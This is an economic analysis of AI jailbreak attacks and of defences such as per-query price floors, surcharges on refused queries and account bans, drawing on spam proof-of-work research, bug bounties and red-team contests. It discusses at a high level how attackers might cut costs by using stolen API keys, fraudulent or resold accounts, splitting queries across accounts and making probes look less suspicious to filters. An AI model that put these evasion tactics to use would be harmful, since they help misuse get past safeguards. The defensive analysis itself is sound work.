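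For human attackers, time often costs more than queries. Davies's team at the UK institute took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break each of the latest models it tested from several companies. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that work would cost $50 to $500. Breaking the model that took over seven hours would cost more than $700, which is higher than any cost for Grok or Gemini in FAR.AI's table, excluding entries that are only lower bounds.

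The long automated searches also took much more labour than their low query costs suggest. According to UK AISI, the method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Three weeks of full-time work at $100 an hour would cost $12,000. Queries would add $330, so doubling their price would raise the total by less than 3 percent.

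However, an attacker pays most of this labour cost only once. After that, the main cost of another search is queries, as long as the method still works. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed defences against this method. If AI agents took over more of the development work, labour would become a smaller part of the total cost and a price floor would have a larger effect.

A public contest better shows what people's time costs in practice. In early 2025, Anthropic invited people to attack its classifiers and paid rewards through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one had found a fully universal jailbreak.

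According to UK AISI, people spent over 3,700 hours testing this system, and one attack fully succeeded. If all those hours went into the contest, participants spent about 44 seconds on each chat and earned an average of $15 an hour. At $100 an hour, their time would have been worth $370,000, which is about $1.20 per chat and nearly seven times the rewards. A charge of 10 cents per chat would have raised the cost of each chat by only 8 percent.

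At $100 an hour, the participants' time was therefore worth more than the whole prize, even without a charge on queries. But many presumably valued their time at less than that, and they may also have competed for recognition or because they enjoyed the challenge. Competition can remove the profit from a jailbreak bounty, as it does for spam bots, but when people compete, much of what they spend is time rather than fees.

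### What companies and criminals might pay

Bounties give the clearest prices for universal jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for defeating its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. Doubling the reward doubles the price per query at which searching for a jailbreak stops being worthwhile. If a company raised its bounty when it introduced a price floor, its invited testers could have as much incentive as before.

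Bounties also show how much more a reusable jailbreak is worth. For an earlier model, ChatGPT agent, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the bounty's questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Either winner would have had all ten answers, but the single prompt would probably have worked on other questions too.

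Anthropic has also increased its top reward, from $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain to $25,000 in 2025 for attacks on the classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In 2026, it opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and proposed a way to rate their severity. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs, so no single value of *V* can cover both.

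A bounty reflects what a jailbreak is worth to the company that wants to fix it. The market for software flaws may be a better guide to what a criminal or a government would pay. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, wanted to buy information on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal says he would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments, which bid up prices.

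A jailbreak differs from a zero-day in two ways that probably lower its price. It helps with an attack that the buyer must still carry out, whereas a zero-day gives the buyer a way into someone's system. An AI company can also block a jailbreak for all users at once, while a software flaw stays useful against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

A cybersecurity jailbreak could still be worth more than one zero-day. Axios reports that a leading AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on its own. If a jailbreak let a criminal use such a model to find three flaws worth $50,000 each before the company noticed, the jailbreak would be worth up to $150,000, minus the cost of running the model.

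Competing models limit what a jailbreak is worth. If two models can give an attacker the same help, and one costs $102 to break, a jailbreak for the other is worth little more than $102 to that attacker. A jailbreak for a stronger model is worth more only to the extent that the model gives better help. The cost of finding a jailbreak also limits its resale price, because nobody with the right tools would pay $50,000 for one they could find themselves for $316.

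Market prices are a poor guide to what a jailbreak is worth to attackers who want to cause harm for political or personal reasons. A terrorist group might value help with a weapon very highly, but its budget and its other needs, such as materials or equipment, limit what it would pay. If the rest of a project costs $200,000, a $5,000 search for a jailbreak adds only 2.5 percent.

### How high the price would have to go

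The break-even price per query is the value of a jailbreak divided by the number of queries. The next table compares a $50,000 prize with a value of $500, which might be the most a hobbyist would spend.

| Length of search | Result | Break-even price for $50,000 | Break-even price for $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 queries | Universal jailbreak | 6.25 cents | 0.06 cents |
| 660,000 queries | Universal jailbreak | 7.6 cents | 0.08 cents |
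| 50 queries | One answer | $1,000 | $10 |
| 8 queries | One answer | $6,250 | $62.50 |

One answer will rarely be worth $50,000, so the last two prices in that column are extreme cases. If an answer is worth $100, the break-even price for an eight-query search is $12.50 per query, which is still 200 times the break-even price for an 800,000-query search with a $50,000 prize. A minimum price of 10 cents per query would make both long searches unprofitable and add less than a dollar to the cost of the short one.

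A price floor could therefore be a practical defence against methods that need hundreds of thousands of queries. It would have little effect on attackers who can switch to a method that needs far fewer, which they can often do by putting more work into each query.

FAR.AI reports the costs of its test searches in dollars, so we can calculate how many times as high the price would have to be for each search to cost $50,000. Finding a Gemini jailbreak for explosives costs $316, so the price would have to be about 158 times as high. It would have to be about 86 times as high for cyberattacks on Gemini, the most expensive successful search in the table, and about 490 times as high for chemical requests on Grok, the cheapest.

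FAR.AI found 18 jailbreaks through random search against Gemini at an average of $278 each, so it spent about $5,000. This paid for at least 40,000 attempts, so each cost no more than about 12.5 cents. Multiplying that by 158 gives a minimum price of up to $20 per attempt, and few ordinary questions are worth that much to the person asking.

These calculations combine the cost of searching one company's model with a bounty from another. OpenAI offers $50,000 for biological jailbreaks of its own models, and FAR.AI found none. The same search would cost over $14,200 on GPT-5.6 Sol, if it succeeded at all, so the price would have to rise by a factor of no more than 3.5 for the search to cost as much as the bounty. Since the cost of a search is *c*/*p*, each cent added to the price per query raises that cost more when safeguards have already made success rare. A price floor is therefore most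 effective where strong safeguards make it least necessary, unless an attacker has a cheaper method, such as the institute's $210 search.

Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in contest prizes across 19 challenges and 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents per conversation. Anthropic's 2025 contest paid about 18 cents per conversation. If participants had paid more than these amounts per conversation, they would have lost money as a group, even without counting the value of their time. Some would still have made a profit, because successful testers are usually more skilled than the rest.

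### Which attackers give up first

Suppose three attackers search for the $316 jailbreak of Gemini until they succeed or run out of money. If each dollar spent is equally likely to lead to success, an attacker with budget *B* succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*B*/*K*), where *K* is the average cost of a search.

| Attacker's budget | Success at today's price | At 10 times the price | At 100 times the price |
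|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 27% | 3% | 0.3% |
| $1,000 | 96% | 27% | 3% |
| $50,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 79% |

A tenfold price increase almost eliminates the poorest attacker's chance of success and sharply reduces the chance of the attacker with $1,000, but it barely changes the chance of the one with $50,000. A price floor therefore stops hobbyists first and the best-funded attackers last. An expert who needs two candidates instead of 56 can also afford a much higher price on the same budget.

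Safeguards usually aren't meant mainly for the most capable attackers, so failing to stop them isn't necessarily a serious weakness. UK AISI says that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist lower-skilled attackers, who may have smaller query budgets and less time to develop an attack. A government weapons programme has its own scientists and needs an AI model's help much less than an amateur does. If most of the preventable harm comes from amateurs, a measure that stops only them could still be worthwhile.

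In its 2025 report on the safeguards for its more capable models, Anthropic also says that they must withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attacker doesn't need much skill to persist, only enough money to continue. A higher price would make this harder for someone with $1,000 but would do little to stop a group with $50,000.

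A minimum price is less likely to stop amateurs if they don't need to search. In one of Davies's examples, a public attack that his team already knew about broke the model in 10 minutes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a simple web search. An amateur who copies a working jailbreak needs only a few queries, which would cost a few dollars at $1 each.

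Companies often block exact copies of well-known jailbreaks, so amateurs may have to adapt the ones they find, and many can't. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts in its public testing. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded, but those who did averaged 133 successes each. Lack of skill already stops many people who pay little or nothing per query. A price floor adds protection only against people who would eventually have succeeded, can't afford the higher price, and can't get a jailbreak from someone else.

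This group probably matters more for cyberattacks and fraud than for biological weapons. An amateur with $100 can use a harmful program immediately, so the search may account for most of the crime's cost. Someone making a biological weapon also needs a laboratory, materials and months of work. Anyone who can pay for all of that can probably also pay ten times as much for queries.

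## Lessons from email postage: honest users and stolen access

A minimum price per query would apply to every customer of an AI company, but it would deter only attackers who pay it. Researchers encountered both problems about twenty years ago, when they considered stopping spam by making every email slightly costly to send. Email services never widely adopted the idea, so most of the evidence consists of calculations, though these used real data on what spammers charged and how many emails ordinary people sent.

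### A small cost for every email

In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle for each email. They didn't want to charge money, because a note between friends would then cost about as much as a stamp. They also thought that charging only the actual cost of carrying an email would not deter junk mail.

Solving the puzzle might take the sender's computer ten seconds, while the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. Each puzzle depended on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender couldn't reuse an old answer. Puzzles also had to take as much work to solve together as separately, so that a thousand emails would take a thousand times as much work as one. Computer scientists now call this kind of scheme proof of work.

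Even this first proposal had exemptions. Recipients could keep a list of regular correspondents who could email them without solving a puzzle. For bulk mail that people wanted, such as conference announcements, a central authority would use a secret shortcut to solve the puzzles for a fee.

### How much work would stop a spammer

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be if every email required one. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, and looked for a limit that would put spammers out of business without affecting honest senders.

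A spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day, including its purchase price, electricity and internet connection. A spammer with 100 computers who wanted to earn $100 a day needed each one to bring in $2 a day. At the going rate of about 0.005 cents per email, each computer had to send 40,000 emails a day. A puzzle that took about 2.2 seconds to solve for each email would keep a computer from sending that many.

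But if the puzzle drove out some spammers, the rest could raise their prices. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and at that higher price they needed to send only 2,000 emails a day from each computer. To keep them below that number, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds per email. Advertisers could probably have afforded the higher price. About 3 in 100,000 spam emails led to a sale, so an advertiser would pay about $33 per sale, less than the $50 a mortgage lead was worth.

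A limit of 2,000 emails is 33 times what the average honest computer sent. But spammers would buy fast computers, and honest users would keep the ones they had. Even with the fairest puzzles available, slow computers took four times as long as fast ones, which cut the margin to about eight times.

Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic that spammers would use other people's computers. Viruses had already given criminals control of huge numbers of them, and the owners might not notice a puzzle running in the background. If spammers controlled a million computers, keeping spam down to 1 percent of legitimate email would require a puzzle that took 346 seconds, which would limit each computer to 250 emails a day. An honest user's computer would then need almost six hours to send its 60 emails.

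Laurie and Clayton checked both limits against one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The limit for stolen computers would have stopped 1.56 percent of customers from sending some of their email, and the limit for purchased computers would have stopped 0.62 percent. But many people switch on their computers only when they have email to send, and then need to send several messages within an hour. When applied by the hour, the limit for stolen computers would have affected 13 percent of customers, and the limit for purchased computers 5 percent.

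These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Without the rise in spammers' prices, the margin for purchased computers would have been about 170 instead of eight. The 1 percent target also matters. The best filters of the time let through about six spam emails for every hundred legitimate ones, and a target set at that level would have let each stolen computer send 1,500 emails a day, 25 times the honest average. But there would have been little reason to rebuild the email system just to match existing filters.

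The general argument is more reliable than the exact numbers. A uniform cost works well only if it exceeds what attackers gain from a message but is small compared with what honest users gain, or if attackers send far more messages than honest users do. Spammers sent far more than the average person, but some honest users sent a lot of email too.

### A cost that depends on the sender

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, used numbers from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper but dropped the assumption that every sender gets the same puzzle. In their scheme, new senders start with a puzzle that takes 350 seconds to solve. After 14 emails with no detected spam, the puzzle time drops to 10 seconds. If a filter marks an email as spam, the sender goes back to 350 seconds for the next 14 emails.

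In the simulation, a filter caught 99 percent of spam and wrongly flagged 1 percent of legitimate email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, and honest users spent 52. The filter could miss a lot of spam without changing the result much, because each detection affects many later emails. With slightly different settings, spammers still spent an average of 348 seconds per email when the filter caught only 60 percent of their emails.

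This answers the problem of stolen computers, because a computer that needs 349 seconds per email can send only about 250 a day. It is less convincing on honest users, because about 42 of their average 52 seconds per email come from the filter's mistakes. Someone who sends 60 emails a day would trigger a false alarm about every two days, and the next 14 emails would take 82 minutes of computing. The 52-second average is also longer than the 43-second puzzle that Laurie and Clayton expected to inconvenience 5 percent of users.

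Liu and Camp also assumed that everyone would adopt the scheme at once, which they acknowledged almost never happens. A filter that recognises spam this well could also block it without any need for postage. According to Nakamoto, a cryptocurrency site, large email providers such as Gmail and Yahoo controlled most spam with machine learning and sender reputation, without charging per email.

Liu and Camp showed that a cost can work when it falls mainly on suspicious senders. An AI company could also charge more for suspicious queries, but Laurie and Clayton's objections would still apply to a uniform price floor.

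### What a floor would cost honest customers

A business that uses AI to sort customer messages might use 500 tokens of input and 20 tokens of output per message. The table shows the cost per query on several models, using prices from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Pricing*, if the model answers without writing extra reasoning first.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of one query | Price increase with a 1-cent floor | Price increase with a 10-cent floor |
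|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.006 cents | 167-fold | 1,667-fold |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 0.06 cents | 17-fold | 167-fold |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.12 cents | 8-fold | 83-fold |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 0.24 cents | 4-fold | 42-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 0.48 cents | 2-fold | 21-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 0.6 cents | 1.7-fold | 17-fold |

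A query on GPT-6 Luna costs about as much as the going rate for a spam email in 2004. Sorting a million messages costs $60. With a minimum price of 1 cent per query it would cost $10,000, and with a minimum of 10 cents, $100,000. Many businesses would probably stop doing it or do it another way.

OpenAI sells its cheapest models for this kind of work. It designed GPT-6 Luna's predecessor for high-volume jobs where cost matters, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists analyzing documents at large scale and classifying customer interactions as examples of work that can become economical.

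Software agents could also become much more expensive. Suppose an agent on GPT-6 Luna makes 200 calls to finish a task, and each call rereads 20,000 stored tokens at the discounted rate and writes 200 new ones. The task costs about 6 cents today, but it would cost $2 with a 1-cent floor and $20 with a 10-cent floor.

AI companies would find it harder than email providers to tell honest users from abusers, because they can't rely on volume alone. Most honest people sent far less email than spammers did, but a business that uses AI to sort a million messages sends more queries than the longest jailbreak search described earlier, which took 800,000.

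Unlike email providers, AI companies can limit the price floor to their strongest models. This would spare most bulk users, who tend to choose a cheap model. Attackers often want the most capable model, so the loss in safety would be small if the cheaper ones can't give much dangerous help. On Claude Fable 5.2, a 1-cent floor would double the price of sorting a message but wouldn't affect a full answer of 2,000 tokens, which already costs 8 cents.

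Customers could also avoid much of a per-query floor by putting several jobs into one query. With 50 messages in each query, a 1-cent floor would make sorting on GPT-6 Luna about three times as expensive, instead of 167 times. Dwork and Naor required that nobody could save work by combining emails, and a charge per query doesn't meet that condition. If attackers could combine their probes, the floor would lose much of its effect on them too.

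A minimum price per token would prevent this but would make long documents expensive to process. The minimum would have to be about $18 per million tokens for a refused 550-token probe to cost 1 cent. At that price, summarising a 20,000-token contract in 1,000 tokens would cost at least 38 cents, compared with a quarter of a cent on GPT-6 Luna today.

### What it would cost safety testers

Researchers who look for jailbreaks to get them fixed send the same kinds of queries as attackers, so a uniform minimum price would affect both groups in the same way. A minimum of 10 cents per query would have raised the total cost of the UK institute's two long searches from $540 to $146,000. Anthropic and OpenAI developed defences against the method these searches used, so pricing the researchers out could have left a weakness open for longer.

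The effect on public testing would be similar. The 5.7 million attempts that Gray Swan counted would cost at least $57,000 with a 1-cent floor and $570,000 with a 10-cent floor. Costs would rise less for tests that ask for long answers, because many of their queries already cost more than a cent.

A company could exempt testers it knows from the minimum price. Anthropic already says it may offer discounts to academics and researchers. However, exemptions also attract people who pretend to qualify. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited the company's programmes for education, security research and startups. Checking applicants more carefully would reduce this problem but make it harder for unknown researchers to take part.

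### Falling prices

A fixed minimum price becomes a heavier burden as ordinary prices fall. GPT-5.6 Luna originally cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI cut these prices by 80 percent on 30 July 2026. It then released GPT-6 Luna on 22 September at about half the reduced price, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026).

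In less than eight weeks, the cost of sorting one message on OpenAI's cheapest current model fell from 0.062 to 0.006 cents. A minimum price of 1 cent would have been 16 times the ordinary price at the start of that period and 167 times at the end.

Prices have not fallen steadily. GPT-5 Nano, an earlier small model, cost only $0.05 for input and $0.40 for output, according to Metronome's *OpenAI API*. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Luna roughly corresponds to that class, so the 2026 cuts partly reversed an earlier increase. Anthropic's Opus prices have fallen more consistently, from $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1 to $5 and $25 for Opus 5, then $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also cut the price of its more expensive Fable model by a fifth between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

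A company could keep the burden on honest customers from growing by lowering the minimum price whenever it cuts its other prices. But searching for a jailbreak would then become cheaper at the same rate, unless better safeguards made the search longer. Keeping the minimum fixed would preserve the cost of the search, but honest customers with short queries would not benefit from most of the price cuts.

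### Attackers who don't pay the listed price

All these calculations assume that the person sending the queries also pays for them. A program usually identifies its owner with an API key, a secret string of characters that works like a password. If someone steals the key, the owner is billed for the thief's queries. A higher price increases what the owner may lose, but the thief still pays nothing per query.

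There is good evidence that attackers use unauthorized access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC says AI has lowered attackers' costs, largely because hacking software is widely available and attackers can combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It also warns that attackers using AI can find a forgotten key in minutes, though it doesn't say how often they steal keys to AI services.

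Anthropic's report on distillation, the model copying described earlier, gives a better idea of the possible scale. Anthropic says three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million. The companies went through resellers because Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying requests with those of other customers, and replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them.

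These companies were copying the model, not looking for jailbreaks, and they may have paid the full price or more. A minimum price would probably have made little difference to them, because the long answers that are useful for training often cost more than a few cents anyway. But they sent twenty times as many queries as the longest jailbreak search needed. A network of this size could easily handle such a search, and some of its customers might pay much less than the listed price.

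A price floor can still make stolen access less useful. Suppose an attacker buys stolen keys for $20 each, and each key can run up $1,000 in charges before it stops working. At 0.6 cents per query, a search of 660,000 queries uses up four keys, which cost $80. With a 10-cent floor, the same search uses up 66 keys, which cost $1,320. An attacker who paid the listed price would need $66,000, more than the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak. At these prices, the floor would deter an attacker who pays the listed price, but one with stolen keys would still make a large profit.

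The puzzle in Laurie and Clayton's calculation worked similarly. It cost the spammer nothing on a stolen computer but limited how many emails that computer could send. How well such a limit works depends on how easily criminals can replace what they use up. Finding 66 keys is harder than finding four, but it may not be very hard for a network that can run 20,000 accounts.

Free credit causes a similar problem. Anthropic gives new API users a small amount of it. If the credit were $5, 24,000 fraudulent accounts would have $120,000 to spend, enough for 1.2 million queries at 10 cents each. A company that introduced a minimum price would have to make free credit harder to get, including for honest newcomers.

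Neither the NCSC nor Anthropic estimates how many jailbreak searches use stolen, resold or free access. Amateurs may not know where to find such access, or may fear that a reseller will cheat them. But the higher the listed price, the more an attacker saves by avoiding it, so a minimum price would also bring illegal resellers more customers.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

Attackers who do pay can switch to a company that charges less. Suppose a jailbreak is worth $50,000 to an attacker on the strongest model and $40,000 on another company's slightly weaker one, and finding either takes 660,000 queries at 0.6 cents each. Help from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, would be worth $20,000 to the same attacker.

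Nobody can impose a price per query on a model that runs on hardware the attacker owns or rents. If a suitable computer costs $2 an hour to rent and answers ten short queries a second, 660,000 queries take about 18 hours and cost $37. The attacker may need fewer, since no company is filtering the requests or banning accounts.

The next table shows the attacker's profit from each model, with and without a floor of 10 cents per query.

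| | No floor | Floor at the first company only | Floor at both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | $46,000 | not worth searching | not worth searching |
| Second company's model | $36,000 | $36,000 | not worth searching |
| Open-weight model | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

If only the first company sets a floor, the attacker moves to the second and loses $10,000 in profit. If both do, the attacker turns to the open-weight model and loses another $16,000. A floor therefore removes only the extra help a better model would have given. This could still matter a great deal if only the strongest models can help with the most dangerous tasks, but it matters little if a cheaper model is good enough. The NCSC's remark about open models suggests that this is already true of some cyberattacks.

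Honest customers can switch companies too, so a company has a reason not to set a minimum price on its own. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that customers had recently become much more interested in price, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to justify charging more. A company that raised the price of a short query from 0.006 cents to 1 cent would probably lose most of the customers who send short queries in bulk, while attackers could continue searching at a rival.

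If every company charged the same minimum price per query, none would lose customers to the others, and attackers would have fewer alternatives. But bulk users would have to pay more, combine their queries, or run an open-weight model themselves. Companies that rent out open-weight models would also have to adopt the minimum, and each could attract customers by refusing.

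## Charging for failed probes, banning accounts and repairing flaws

A uniform price floor raises the price of a short query by the same amount for honest customers and attackers. Other measures affect attackers more than honest customers, because most of an attacker's queries fail and many trigger a filter. An AI company can charge for those failures or close the accounts that produce them. It can also find and repair a flaw before an attacker profits from it.

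### Why cheap failures encourage spam

Blockchain designers also have to decide how much to charge for a failed probe. A sender reserves a maximum amount of gas for each transaction, but a probe that finds nothing typically uses only a fraction of it. Some networks charge only for the gas used, while others, such as Monad, charge for all the gas reserved, which makes failed probes more expensive.

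Wang and colleagues compared the two rules in an extension of their model. If a block has spare room and contains a single price gap, their equation for charging by gas used simplifies to

number of probes = (value of the gap − cost of a successful probe) / cost of a failed probe.

In the earlier example with a floor of 20, the gap is worth 5,400 and a probe costs 400. If every probe is charged in full, 12.5 probes enter. If a failed probe is charged for only a quarter of its gas, it costs 100 and 50 probes enter. The difference is smaller when the same value is spread over several gaps, because more probes succeed and cost the full 400. With ten gaps, about 30 probes enter instead of 50.

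If an operator charged by gas used, raising the price floor from 20 to about 53 could bring the one-gap example back down to 12.5 probes, but honest use would fall from 1,080 to 880 units of gas. Charging for reserved gas removes the same spam without raising the floor, although users who reserve more than they need pay for the excess. The floor that stops spam completely is 120 under both rules, because someone sending a single probe would expect it to succeed and would expect to pay the full amount.

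AI services mostly charge for what a query uses. At the Claude Fable 5.2 rates used earlier, a refused query costs 0.6 cents and an answered one 8.4 cents. A service could instead charge for the longest reply a request allows, which would be equivalent to charging for reserved gas. A refused query that allowed 2,000 tokens would then also cost 8.4 cents. Attackers could avoid much of this charge by allowing only short replies, but a charge for the refusal itself would be harder to avoid.

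### What AI companies charge for a refusal

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests that its classifiers blocked before the model had written anything, according to *Claude Platform* (2026), its log of changes to the service. On 24 September it started charging for them again in three areas: biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

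Some blocked requests remain free, but Anthropic still counts them towards the customer's rate limits, so they use up some of the queries an account can send. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model has already written.

Attackers therefore paid nothing for blocked biology queries between June and September. In the earlier model, an attacker who doubts that a jailbreak exists eventually gives up if queries have any positive price, but never gives up if they are free. The restored charge is still small. At Fable 5.2 rates, 330,000 blocked queries of 500 tokens each would cost $1,320, which would hardly discourage someone seeking a $50,000 prize.

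xAI charges a genuine surcharge. Its price list sets a fee of 5 cents for each request that xAI catches before generation in its Responses API, one of the ways customers can reach its models. On Grok 4.7, a 500-token question with a 2,000-token answer costs only 1.3 cents, so a caught request costs nearly four times as much as a full answer. If xAI finds a violation after the model has begun to generate a reply, it charges for the generation as usual.

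With this fee, a search in which the company caught 330,000 requests would cost at least $16,500. The fee would have to be about 15 cents for those requests to cost $50,000. The fee also wouldn't apply to harmful requests that the filter misses. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to break in FAR.AI's test.

The cost of a refusal can also depend on how the safeguard works. In *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe requests for free, but that Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the request and writes a refusal, and Google charges for all the tokens. This is one customer's complaint, not Google's official terms. At Fable 5.2 rates, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the cost of a short refusal from 0.6 to 4.6 cents.

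### Who would pay a surcharge

Whether a surcharge is fair depends mostly on how often the filter flags honest users' queries. Suppose it flags half of an attacker's queries and one in 1,000 honest ones. A 20-cent surcharge on each flagged query then adds an average of 10 cents to an attacker's query and 0.02 cents to an honest one.

The surcharge is much better for honest customers than a uniform floor. Sorting a million messages on GPT-6 Luna, which costs $60 today, would cost $260 with the surcharge and $100,000 with a 10-cent floor. But even rare mistakes by the filter would more than quadruple the cost of this job, because the surcharge is so much larger than the ordinary price of a query. If the filter flagged only one honest query in 100,000, the surcharge would add $2.

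Honest users could still pay most of the surcharges because they far outnumber attackers. If one query in 10,000 comes from an attacker, ten million queries include 1,000 from attackers, and the filter flags 500 of them. It also flags about 10,000 honest queries, so honest users pay 95 percent of the surcharges.

Most customers would rarely pay the charge, but a biologist who sent 1,000 queries a day and had 10 percent of them flagged would pay $20 a day. Anthropic warns that useful life-science research can trigger its biology classifier and that harmless security work can trigger its cyberattack classifier. A larger charge would therefore require a more accurate filter.

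A company could protect people who rarely trip the filter by not charging for the first few flagged queries on each account. With an allowance of 20 per account, an attacker would need 16,500 accounts to send 330,000 flagged queries for free. The biologist would use up the allowance in a morning, so frequent users in sensitive fields would need some other exemption.

Like a price floor, a surcharge leaves short searches cheap. An attacker who needs eight queries for an answer and has half of them flagged pays only 80 cents in surcharges. The surcharge also gives attackers a reason to avoid the filter. If the share of flagged queries falls from half to a tenth, the average surcharge falls from 10 cents to 2 cents per query. The search then costs less, unless the more cautious queries are also less likely to succeed.

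### Prices that rise with suspicion

A company can raise the charge for each flagged query as evidence against a user accumulates. The proof-of-work scheme that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed in 2022 against model copying works in a similar way. It estimates how much each answer reveals about the model, adds up these estimates for each user, and compares the total with what an honest user would have learned from the same number of queries. The time the user needs to solve the next puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

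One test targeted a model that recognised handwritten digits. An honest user's 10,000 queries took 84 seconds with the puzzles and 74 without them. An attacker who sent the same number of unrelated photographs needed almost six hours.

Charging suspicious users more worked well against attackers who behaved unusually, but it barely affected the most effective attack. That attack used unlabelled images similar to the model's own training data, so its queries looked like an honest user's. Its 8,000 queries took 67 seconds instead of 59, and the resulting copy was 99.5 percent accurate.

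Attackers can also divide their queries among several accounts, so that no account's total grows large. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested pricing each query separately, regardless of the user's history, but left this for future work.

Honest behaviour is harder to define for a general-purpose model. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) considers models whose outputs customers can adapt to many different tasks. Because the company can't anticipate those tasks, any query might be legitimate, so it is difficult to decide how hard each user's puzzle should be. Giving everyone a small puzzle could still prevent flooding, but that would amount to a uniform price. Chat models have even more varied uses, though harmful requests may be easier to recognise than attempts to copy a model, because their content can reveal their purpose.

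Companies can also make suspicious queries less useful instead of more expensive. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) proposed a defence against model copying that scores each query by its length, its wording and the number of earlier queries in the session. Once the score is high enough, the service's answers include a remark that points to an obscure topic. A program that bases its next question on earlier answers then wastes part of its query budget on facts of little use to the copy.

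The scoring is crude, because words such as "explain" and "which" raise suspicion even though plenty of honest people use them in long conversations. A mistake does little harm to an honest user, since the answer remains correct and only gains an irrelevant sentence, but a filter this crude would be a poor basis for charging money or closing accounts. As with other running totals, attackers can also delay detection by splitting their queries across sessions.

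In Dai and Dong's tests, the defence reduced the copies' agreement with the original model by an average of 6.2 percent. This modest effect depends on the attacker choosing questions in a particular way. Neither this scheme nor the proof-of-work puzzles were tested against jailbreak searches.

### A ban as a price

Closing an account also makes flagged queries more expensive, because the attacker has to replace the account. If an account costs $20 and the company closes it after 100 flagged queries, each flagged query costs the attacker an extra 20 cents.

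If the company flags half the queries in the 660,000-query search, the attacker uses up 3,300 accounts and spends $66,000 on them. A price floor would have to add 10 cents to every query from every customer to cost the attacker as much. The next table shows how the result depends on the two assumptions.

| Price of an account | Flagged queries before a ban | Accounts needed | Total cost of accounts | Equivalent charge on every query |
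|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1,000 | 330 | $6,600 | 1 cent |
| $20 | 100 | 3,300 | $66,000 | 10 cents |
| $20 | 10 | 33,000 | $660,000 | $1 |
| $1 | 100 | 3,300 | $3,300 | 0.5 cents |
| $1 | 10 | 33,000 | $33,000 | 5 cents |

These account prices and limits are hypothetical. A criminal network that opens thousands of accounts may get them cheaply, but a search could still require more than it can easily supply. Even the network described earlier, which had over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, would struggle to supply 33,000 for one search.

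Bans also have to be fast, because one account could send all 660,000 queries in about six hours, even at the lowest token limit OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI reviewed flagged accounts only once a day, the attacker might finish the search with a single $20 account.

Short searches can escape bans. The earlier attacker with 20 questions sends only 160 queries. If the company flags half of them, the attacker has 80 flags, below the limit of 100. Lowering the limit to ten would catch this attacker but also put many more honest users at risk of a ban.

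An honest customer can lose far more from a ban than the price of a new account. If a business has built its product on the service, a ban would interrupt that product for everyone who uses it. Since 20 October 2026, Anthropic has let businesses identify which of their own customers sent each request, so Anthropic can ban one customer without cutting off the whole business. This allows a stricter limit with less harm to others, if the business identifies its customers accurately.

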